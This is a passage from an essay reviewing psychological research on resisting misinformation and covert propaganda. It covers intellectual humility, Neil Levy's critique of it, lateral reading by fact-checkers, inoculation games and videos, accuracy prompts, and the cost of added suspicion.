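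Much of that advantage may come from something open-mindedness shares with other traits. Open-minded thinkers also tended to do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, doubt conspiracy theories and see little depth in random strings of impressive words. A statistical model suggested that one underlying quality, which Hubeny and colleagues call reflective open-mindedness, explained most of the links between these traits and discernment.

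However, open-minded thinking did not make people fairer to the other side. In the first study, open-minded people showed slightly more myside bias than others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for party. In the second, there was no clear link between open-mindedness and myside bias.

The results for humility are mixed. Bowes (2023), in *Reducing polarization and misinformation susceptibility through intellectual humility?*, found less myside bias among intellectually humble people across political identities. Hubeny and colleagues found the same in their political study, but only after controlling for party, and did not find it in their vaccine study. A propagandist who flatters his audience may therefore still succeed with people who sincerely believe in weighing both sides.

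### Reminding people that they can be wrong

Surveys can't show whether becoming humbler would change what someone believes. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test, three studies with 889 people in all, reported in *Fallibility Salience Increases Intellectual Humility*. Dolan (2022) describes each study in *Intellectually humble individuals are more likely to investigate political misinformation*.

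In one study, 289 people saw a real or a fake headline about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Those told to investigate it became more likely to believe the real headline and less likely to believe the fake one. Another 285 people read a fake headline that either suited their politics or didn't. The more intellectually humble participants said they were more likely to check its source or read the full article, even when the headline suited their politics.

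The final study included an exercise meant to make people humbler. One group answered three science questions that seem easy but that most people get wrong, such as which mountain peak is farthest from the centre of the Earth (Chimborazo in Ecuador, not Everest), and then wrote about why it is all right to recognise the limits of one's knowledge. A comparison group answered questions about office technology and wrote about its benefits. All 315 participants then read a fake headline and said how likely they were to investigate it.

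People who had answered the trick questions scored higher on humility, and people with higher scores were more willing to investigate. The researchers chose at random who got the trick questions, so those questions must have caused the higher scores. But the link between humility and willingness to investigate is again a correlation, because researchers can't assign humility scores at random.

No one followed the same people from the reminder to a correct belief, either. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the reminder makes ten more people in every hundred intend to check a headline, half of them do it, and checking corrects the mistakes of two in five of those who check. Only two more people in a hundred would end up right. Because some people drop out at each step, even a good reminder could have a small effect on what people believe.

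Earlier research suggests that intellectually humble people check the claims that most need checking. *Intellectual Humility Predicts Scrutiny of COVID-19 Misinformation* reports three studies with 1,232 people. In the first, according to PsyPost's *People with greater intellectual humility show greater scrutiny toward fake news* (2021), humbler people were more willing to investigate two fake headlines about COVID-19, but no more willing to investigate two real ones. This means they already suspected the fake headlines before checking them. They may have known more to begin with, in which case reminding other people to be humble wouldn't give them the same suspicions.

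In *The Higher You Think of Yourself, the Harder You Fall*, Secară and Opre (2025) reduced people's overconfidence without reducing their trust in fake health articles, such as one on curing tuberculosis with vitamin C. Their 395 Romanian participants, mostly young women, took memory and general knowledge tests and said how sure they were of each answer. Some then learned how many answers they had got wrong and how confident they had been in them, while others learned only how long they had taken. Perhaps the feedback convinced people that they were bad at quizzes but gave them little reason to doubt their judgement of medical news. Neither open-minded nor analytical thinking predicted trust in the fake articles, so the advantage that Hubeny and colleagues found doesn't appear everywhere.

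Reminders may matter most for people who are already committed to a false belief, but few researchers study these people. Gollwitzer (2024) did so in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs* and found moderate support for the idea that humility helps people give up a false belief when they receive accurate information. But Bowes and Fazio point out that among the committed vaccine opponents and political conspiracy theorists in that research, the humbler ones believed more conspiracy theories. This could be a quirk of studying only people with similar beliefs, or it could mean that in some circles distrusting doctors and officials is considered humble.

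### Whether humility can destroy good beliefs

Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, thinks there is already too much intellectual humility. He starts from experiments in which people try to explain how a policy would work, find that they can't, and become less extreme in their opinions. The psychologists who ran the experiments welcomed this result. Levy objects that hardly anyone's support for a policy rests on understanding how it works, and that it shouldn't.

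A woman who supports vaccination against measles probably can't explain how the vaccine works, how much it costs to produce and deliver, or what else the money could buy. She still has good reasons to support it, because she has heard about it from people who understand these things, or from people in touch with them. When she finds that she can't explain the vaccine, she learns only about her own understanding. If she then becomes less confident in the vaccine, she has lost a belief that she was right to hold.

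Levy offers two reasons to think that people do rely on others in this way. One can guess many of a person's policy opinions from her party, which would be strange if she had worked each one out herself. People also rate their own understanding of a natural phenomenon more highly after hearing that experts understand it, as if they shared the experts' knowledge.

Levy ultimately blames humility less than epistemic individualism, the idea that a responsible person accepts only what she has examined for herself. Someone who holds this idea and then discovers that she can't judge the evidence will humbly lower her confidence. Levy warns that bad actors can exploit this by prompting people to reflect until they give up well-founded beliefs.

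The experiments support only part of this. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the original 2013 experiment, people's opinions did not become more moderate. Levy uses a 2022 study by Steven Sloman and Marc-Lluís Vives to explain the discrepancy. In that study, explaining policies made people more moderate about student debt and medicine prices, but not about background checks for gun buyers or the conditions for citizenship, which people treat as matters of principle. Levy suggests that people had come to see the policies in the 2013 experiment as matters of principle by the time Crawford and Ruscio tested them. That is plausible, but it could excuse almost any failed replication unless somebody measures this change beforehand.

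Another problem for Levy's argument is that experts disagree about policies such as cancelling student debt, so a person who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" may be closer to what the evidence supports. Levy accepts that this can happen, but thinks people would lose confidence just as readily on questions where experts do know the answer. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to explain something experts agree on, such as the safety of an established vaccine, and see whether they came to doubt it.

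He also argues that a voter can reasonably adopt her party's position, because parties have ways of combining expert advice with the values they stand for. But Democrats and Republicans adopt opposite positions on the same questions by this method, and where the question is factual, at least one side has relied on bad advice. Those voters would benefit from being less confident, as would someone who takes her opinions from a commentator whom a foreign state has secretly promoted.

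Surveys also provide evidence against Levy's view. If humility generally weakened trust in experts, humble people should be more hesitant about vaccines, but Bowes and Fazio found that they were more willing to get vaccinated (a correlation of 0.11) and followed more of the official precautions against COVID-19 (0.34). In the 2021 survey, humbler people were also slightly more likely to believe neutral, true stories. Levy could still be right about exercises in humility, however, because someone who has been humble for years may have learned whom to trust, while someone who has just failed to explain a flat tax has learned only that she doesn't understand it.

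Levy distrusts such surveys in any case, because some people answer them insincerely. They may want to support their party or just annoy the psychologists. In one experiment Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that a photograph of Donald Trump's inauguration showed a bigger crowd than a similar one of Barack Obama's, which they can hardly have believed. Insincere answers could even create a link between humility and true beliefs. Suppose there is no such link among sincere people, but 4 per cent of participants answer mischievously. They score two standard deviations lower than the others on humility and two higher on false beliefs. The correlation among all participants would then be

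−(0.04 × 0.96 × 2 × 2) ÷ (1 + 0.04 × 0.96 × 4) ≈ −0.13,

nearly as strong as the average of −0.15 that Bowes and Fazio found. The example is an extreme one, and most studies try to remove careless participants, but a test of attention won't catch someone who reads every question and enjoys giving outrageous answers. Experiments like Koetke and colleagues' have an advantage here, because random assignment spreads such people evenly between the groups.

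### Letting doubt follow the evidence

The best reply to Levy is that humility should depend on a person's evidence. The philosopher Allan Hazlett defines humility as having the right attitudes towards one's own beliefs. On his view, as Alfano and colleagues describe it, if two equally well-informed people disagree about who will win an election, a humble person can keep her prediction but gives up the further belief that it is correct.

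The woman who can't explain the measles vaccine was wrong only about how well she understood it, and humility should correct that. Her evidence for the vaccine is what doctors and health agencies say, and it is as good as it was before. If 95 in 100 ordinary people can't explain how a good vaccine works, about 95 in 100 couldn't explain a bad one either. Her failure is equally likely in both cases, so it shouldn't change her confidence in the vaccine. Learning that a health agency had hidden trial results should lower her confidence, because that is much more likely to happen with a bad vaccine than with a good one.

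Levy also thinks the discovery should lead people to rethink the grounds of their belief, not to lower their confidence in it. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about what to call the mistake. Levy thinks people who lose confidence are showing real humility, but that it leads them to the wrong response because they have a false idea of how a responsible person forms beliefs. Hazlett wouldn't count losing confidence without a reason as humility.

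Either way, telling people that they might be wrong isn't enough. They also need to ask what their belief rests on and whether the new information has anything to do with it.

### Overclaiming, sharing and changing one's mind

Humility seems to help most against overclaiming. Bowes and Fazio cite research in which humble people were better at telling real topics from invented ones when asked which they had heard of. This could help a reader notice that she knows nothing about a supposed research centre, instead of imagining that she has come across it before.

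Intellectually humble people also seem more willing to look into a suspicious story and consider evidence against their own views. The effect of humility on sharing is less certain. In the surveys of 4,800 partisans, humbler people were clearly more restrained about sharing stories that attack opponents, but the average effect across other studies was only 0.06.

A campaign that sows doubt is a harder test of intellectual humility. When RT tells viewers to question more, the advice sounds a lot like humility, and nobody can honestly deny that she might be wrong. A viewer who applies it equally to everything will trust a careful newspaper less without trusting RT any more, which may be all the sponsor wants. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* that even well-meant warnings can have this effect. Doubting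 in proportion to the evidence would protect a viewer, but she would need to know something about how reliable each source has been.

False balance also exploits humility. Levy notes that a debate between rival specialists may convince the audience that the subject is beyond them. Suppose 95 of 100 specialists agree, and a television channel invites one from each side. A humble viewer who thinks both know more than she does, and gives them equal weight, will give each side a 50 per cent chance of being right. An arrogant viewer who dismisses one of them might come closer to the truth by luck. To judge correctly, the humble viewer needs to know how many specialists each speaker represents, but a sponsor can also try to hide that by promoting the minority until it looks like half.

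Why someone is curious may also matter. Zedelius, Gross and Schooler, in *Inquisitive but not discerning*, found that people who explore ideas for pleasure tended to be humble and good at judging information. People who seek knowledge mainly to get rid of uncertainty were too open to inaccurate information. They resemble the anxious newspaper reader Ellul described, who wants somebody to make sense of the fragments of news. If an exercise in humility leaves such people feeling unsure, they may accept the next explanation they hear, and propagandists are usually ready to supply one.

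None of these studies tested whether intellectually humble people are better at noticing a hidden sponsor. The questionnaires measure whether people doubt their own opinions, but covert sponsors often choose people whose opinions they already like. Tenet's commentators could have re-examined all their views on Ukraine without getting any closer to discovering that RT was funding them. They needed to doubt that their investor existed, and although one of them did have doubts about the investor, he raised them with the wrong person.

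## Trials of habits that can be taught

Someone who doubts her investor or a website still has to know where to look for an answer. Researchers have tried to teach people how to find one, along with quicker habits such as pausing before sharing a story. The most useful trials compare people who learned a habit with people who didn't, and check whether the learners got better at telling true from false or only became more suspicious.

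### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what independent sources say about who is behind it. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) described the habit in *Lateral Reading* after watching professional fact-checkers. They asked ten fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University to judge live websites while thinking aloud. They chose historians because historians evaluate sources for a living.

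One task was to compare articles about school bullying from two American doctors' organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members, and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article looked like neutral medical guidance, but it advised schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on any particular group, even though studies have found that gay pupils are bullied more than others.

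Seven of the ten historians commented on the College's references, which made the article look scholarly. Some were to medical journals, but others were to Yahoo News blogs and a free online dictionary. One historian thought the article was probably reliable because a doctor had written it and it cited experts. Five historians couldn't say which organisation was more trustworthy, and 15 of the 25 students chose the College.

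All ten fact-checkers chose the Academy. On average they left the College's page after 32 seconds. One left after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name, and read its Wikipedia entry, which cited a newspaper story and reports by two civil rights organisations. When he came back to the article a little over a minute later, he recognised its advice not to single out any group as a reference to gay pupils, among others. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

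Another task involved a hidden sponsor. The website minimumwage.com argues that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. It describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a non-profit research organisation. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute, but neither website mentions the firm. After five minutes, the researchers prompted anyone who hadn't reached the institute to find out who was behind the site.

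| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judgement of the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time for those who found it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The fact-checkers also judged the Academy's site best, so they weren't just more suspicious than the others. But the groups were small, and the researchers awarded points for finding out who ran a site, which is close to what fact-checkers do for a living.

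The groups were more alike when the researchers told them to find out who had paid for a lawsuit. The students who found the funder's name did so fastest, though they often relied on partisan websites. One historian never found it, because he spent nearly three minutes reading a court document that didn't mention the funder. Historians learn to prefer original documents, which helps them write history but is a slow way to identify a sponsor. Part of the fact-checkers' advantage on the other tasks probably came from asking who was behind a page without being told to.

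### Lateral reading in the classroom

People are often taught to judge websites with a checklist. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* describes one, the CRAAP test, in which students examine a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. This encourages them to read the page closely, as the historians did, but a sponsor who controls the page can design it to pass that kind of inspection.

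Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, trained high school teachers in an urban school district to teach the fact-checkers' methods. The teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a required government course. The 271 pupils who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online content than 228 pupils in ordinary classes. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, found that college students could also learn these skills in a self-paced online course.

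Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to assess sources. Some taught lateral reading and others older methods, such as comparing several documents. On average, training improved people's performance by 0.42 standard deviations, which would take a typical student to about the 66th percentile of untrained students. Lateral reading had the largest effects. Training worked better when people practised on the open internet and when they were graduates, so education may make the skill easier to learn, even though most of the historians lacked it.

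The results varied a great deal. Fendt and colleagues expect 95 per cent of similar studies to find effects between −0.33 and 1.17, around an average of 0.42. If the effects follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about (1.17 − 0.42) ÷ 1.96, or 0.38, which puts zero 1.1 standard deviations below the average. The training would then do nothing or make people worse in roughly one study in seven.

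Trials of lateral reading usually measure how well people judge a source and explain their judgement, so they seldom give separate figures for discernment and response bias. They also give more evidence on whether people can learn the habit than on how long they keep it up. Fendt and colleagues think repeated practice may help. Outside the classroom, *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* reports some success with a pop-up that recommended such techniques to members of the public in a social media setting. People could ignore the pop-up, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from lateral reading.

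### Checking an investor

Lateral reading works for checking people as well as websites. Suppose a man who says he is a retired banker from Geneva offers a podcaster $20,000 a month and sends her his CV and a link to his foundation's website. She could study both for an hour and learn only what he wants her to know.

A lateral reader would put them aside and search for his full name, in quotation marks to filter out pages about other people, together with the name of his old bank. Nothing comes up, which is suspicious for a senior banker. She still can't be sure he is invented, so she looks for records he couldn't have written himself. She checks whether the official register lists his foundation, and phones the bank on a number from its own website, not from his CV. If nobody independent can confirm that he exists, she turns the money down.

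Lateral reading would probably have exposed Tenet's supposed investor. It would have worked less well on the CIA's Farfield Foundation, whose trustees were real and rich. A search could have confirmed everything Irving Kristol believed about them without revealing where the foundation got its money. Lateral reading is therefore best at exposing invented backers. A sponsor who pays a real person to act as a front can escape detection, but has to trust that person to keep quiet.

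### When searching makes things worse

Several of the historians tried to read laterally and failed because they searched badly. One wanted to know who ran minimumwage.com, but typed "minimum wage.com" with a space and without quotation marks. She got a whole page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got another page of useless results, and went back to judging the site by its research.

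In 2024, Kevin Aslett and colleagues published five experiments in *Nature* on what happens when people search online to judge whether a news article is true. Searching made people more likely to believe false articles, by about 19 per cent in one experiment. It also made them more likely to believe true articles from low-quality outlets, but didn't consistently do so for true articles from mainstream ones.

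The researchers recorded some participants' search results with a browser extension. The effect appeared mainly among people whose search engines returned low-quality sites. When a story is obscure or new, there may be no good pages about it, so the results consist mostly of sites that repeat it. Researchers call this gap a data void. Readers are more likely to encounter one if they copy a false headline into the search box, because careful outlets seldom use the same words.

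Repeated stories mislead when a reader counts each copy as separate evidence. Suppose she gives a surprising story a one in ten chance of being true, and thinks an outlet is four times as likely to publish such a story when it is true as when it is false. If three outlets each investigated the story and published it, the odds that it is true would rise from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of about 88 per cent. If two of them copied it from the third, the odds should rise only to 4:9, or about 31 per cent. The Iranian operators who placed articles in about a dozen outlets under invented names created this kind of false confirmation.

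The fact-checkers avoided the problem partly by searching for the source instead of the claim. They also looked over the search results before clicking, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. One fact-checker, searching for the man behind the lawsuit, spent nearly 20 seconds reading the results. She skipped the first three, which all came from the organisation he had founded, and opened articles from news outlets and Wikipedia. Advice to "do your own research" leaves out these steps, and Aslett's participants generally had to search without them.

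### Practising on weakened manipulation

Lateral reading takes a few minutes for each source, so nobody will do it for everything in a social media feed. Inoculation is meant to work faster. It is named after vaccination because people practise on weakened examples of manipulation in the hope of resisting stronger ones later.

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds each. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, explains one manipulation technique, and gives a harmless, funny example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In laboratory studies, 6,464 people watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one. They then rated ten social media posts, each shown in either a version that used the technique or a neutral version.

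The table shows how much the videos improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, in standard deviations:

| Technique | Recognising the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| False choices | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
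| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.11 (may be chance) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos had the largest effects on what they directly taught and smaller ones on trust and sharing. Effects were somewhat larger in a repeat of the emotional-language study a year later. Education, numeracy and analytical thinking did not consistently affect how much people benefited, so sophisticated viewers seem to have had about as much to learn as everyone else.

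Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some viewers saw a single question asking which technique a headline used. The researchers compared 11,432 of their answers with 11,200 from similar users who hadn't seen the videos. The viewers did better, by at most 4.5 percentage points. This difference (Cohen's *h* = 0.09) was slightly below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. The gain was small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people who would never take a course.

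Recognising a technique in a test question is also easier than noticing it unprompted. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) examined whether videos about emotional manipulation change how people behave in a simulated feed, and found limited benefits. Such videos wouldn't help people spot calm, accurate propaganda, since the manipulative posts in the video studies were ones that used the techniques, whether or not they were false.

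### Better judgement or more suspicion

Two well-known browser games were earlier attempts to inoculate people against online misinformation. In *Bad News*, players learn the methods of people who spread false news by using those methods themselves. *Go Viral!* does the same for falsehoods about COVID-19. In early studies, players rated fake news as less reliable after playing, and researchers concluded that the players had become better at spotting it.

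Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five of these studies to separate discernment from response bias. Participants had rated each item on a seven-point scale, so the line between "true" and "false" could fall in several places. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for each possible line and plotted one against the other. The area under the curve is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen fake one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

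In a study of 1,771 people who played *Go Viral!*, the average score rose only from 0.89 to 0.90. The table combines all five studies and compares the games with *Tetris* or no game at all. The figures are changes from before to after, in standard deviations:

| | Inoculation games | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.08 (may be chance) |
| Readiness to call items false | +0.57 | +0.16 | 0.41 |

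Players had become more suspicious of all news, true and fake. The original researchers could miss this because the true items in the first study of *Bad News* were obviously reliable, while the fake ones were more ambiguous. A player who has become more suspicious will lower her rating of an ambiguous item but still accept an obviously true one, so she seems to have become better at spotting fakes.

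Later results with *Bad News* are mostly similar. Four research teams repeated an early experiment using more true tweets, and each found that the game reduced belief in true tweets about as much as in false ones. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that the game did not make Indians better at telling true Indian headlines from false ones.

The two largest reanalyses of inoculation disagree about whether it improves discernment. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious. Two of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, also worked on the 2022 videos. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability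 and Criterion* pools individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people and reports that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call news false without improving their discernment.

The two teams may have included different experiments, and the choice of true and fake items can easily change the result. The type of training probably matters too. In four experiments with *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*, players who also did an exercise with feedback on their answers were better at telling real news from fake than those who only played, mostly because they recognised real news better. The evidence suggests that inoculation can teach people discernment if they also find out when they have been too suspicious, while a game that contains only manipulation mostly teaches them to expect it.

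The effects of a single session don't seem to last long. The extra suspicion that *Bad News* produced had disappeared after nine weeks, except in people the researchers had tested repeatedly. In two studies in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, the effect of a short text lasted at least seven days, but that of a five-day game had disappeared by the follow-up.

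Many people may also feel no need for such training. Johnson and Madsen (2024), in *Inoculation hesitancy*, found that people thought they were better than average at detecting misinformation and less likely to come across it, and that they expected inoculation to help others more than themselves. Lyons and colleagues found the same overconfidence in judgements of headlines, and it probably keeps some well-educated people from volunteering for training.

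### Pausing to think about accuracy

An accuracy prompt requires less effort from people than any of these methods. Typically, researchers ask people to judge whether one unrelated headline is accurate, then show them news stories they might share. The prompt contains nothing about the people themselves, unlike the reminders of fallibility in the humility experiments. If Pennycook and Rand are right that people share falsehoods because they don't stop to think, a small nudge should be enough to make them share fewer.

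Psychologists pooled all 20 experiments they had run on accuracy prompts, including the failures, with 26,863 people in total. The prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10 per cent compared with a control group. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise have shared a false story, about 27 would do so after a prompt. In the 16-country study of COVID-19 claims, Arechar and colleagues also found that accuracy prompts and a few short tips on digital literacy each broadly improved the quality of what people were willing to share.

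Accuracy prompts affect sharing more than belief. The pooled analysis of 30 experiments found that they had no significant effect on discernment or response bias. This makes sense, since a prompt gives people no new information and can only remind them to use what they already know. A prompt would also do little against a paid message that is true, and might even make a reader more confident about sharing it.

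Short lists of tips advise readers, for example, to check the source or look for odd formatting. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues tested tips that closely resembled a Facebook campaign. The gap between how accurate people found mainstream and false headlines grew by 26.5 per cent in a representative American sample and by 17.5 per cent among highly educated Indians online. Several weeks later, the researchers could still measure the improvement in the United States but not in India. The tips had no effect on people in a largely rural part of northern India, where far fewer used social media.

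Roozenbeek and colleagues compare their videos with tips on detecting false headlines, for which they cite an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, which combines 49 experiments with 81,155 people, also reports generally favourable results for media literacy training, but "resilience" can mean better discernment or just more suspicion.

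### How much suspicion is worth it

Hoes and colleagues tested this risk on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They showed participants fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, and then asked about true and false claims. They also tested three alternatives. All of these interventions reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. In an earlier experiment by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite, a general warning about misleading information on social media also reduced belief in both.

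Such a warning does more harm when most of what people read is true, and a simple formula gives the point where it stops being worthwhile. Suppose a share *f* of the claims someone meets is false. A warning lowers the chance that she believes a false claim by *a* and the chance that she believes a true one by *b*. She makes fewer mistakes only if

*f* × *a* > (1 − *f*) × *b*.

If one claim in ten is false, a warning prevents more mistakes than it causes only if it lowers belief in true claims by less than a ninth as much as it lowers belief in false ones. A warning that cut belief in false claims by 18 percentage points would do more harm than good if it cut belief in true ones by more than two. In a channel where half the claims are false, the warning would help as long as it lowered belief in false claims more than in true ones. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious,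 but a person may reasonably think that believing one dangerous lie is worse than doubting several unimportant truths.

Many people may already be too doubtful of news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles on how 194,438 participants from 40 countries judged news. People were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Sultan and colleagues found no such tendency in their American experiments, so it isn't universal. Where it exists, people would gain most from learning which sources deserve more trust.

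Money is one of the few things that seem to improve discernment without adding suspicion. In the pooled analysis of 30 experiments, people who could earn a financial reward were better at telling true from false and no more suspicious overall. This suggests that many people have abilities they don't normally bother to use, but ordinary readers aren't paid to be right about foreign policy.

### Training people against state propaganda

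Few of these trials used material from a state campaign. Ilis, Ilis and colleagues (2026) came close in *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, where they showed 44 Romanian high school students headlines about Russia's war in Ukraine. They adapted the false headlines from stories that Romania's defence ministry had debunked, such as a claim that one town paid every Ukrainian refugee €2,000 a month. The students rated 12 headlines, took a one-hour lesson that included lateral reading, and then rated six new ones.

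On a five-point scale, the average credibility rating of false headlines fell from 2.64 to 1.98, while that of true ones hardly changed (from 3.27 to 3.23). With so few students and headlines, this improvement in discernment could be due to chance. There was also no control group, so the later false headlines may simply have been easier to recognise. The students were more willing to share headlines that made them afraid or angry, and Ilis and colleagues think lessons should deal with emotions as well as accuracy.

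The minimumwage.com task remains one of the better tests of whether people can find a hidden sponsor, though the sponsor was a lobbying firm, not a foreign state. The experiments with sponsor labels don't fill this gap, because the researchers told participants who the sponsor was. NewsGuard's fake consultancy suggests how to test training for people who might be paid to speak. Researchers could recruit influencers for a study, teach lateral reading to a random half, and some months later send all of them an offer from an invented firm. They could then count how many in each half checked whether the firm existed before accepting.
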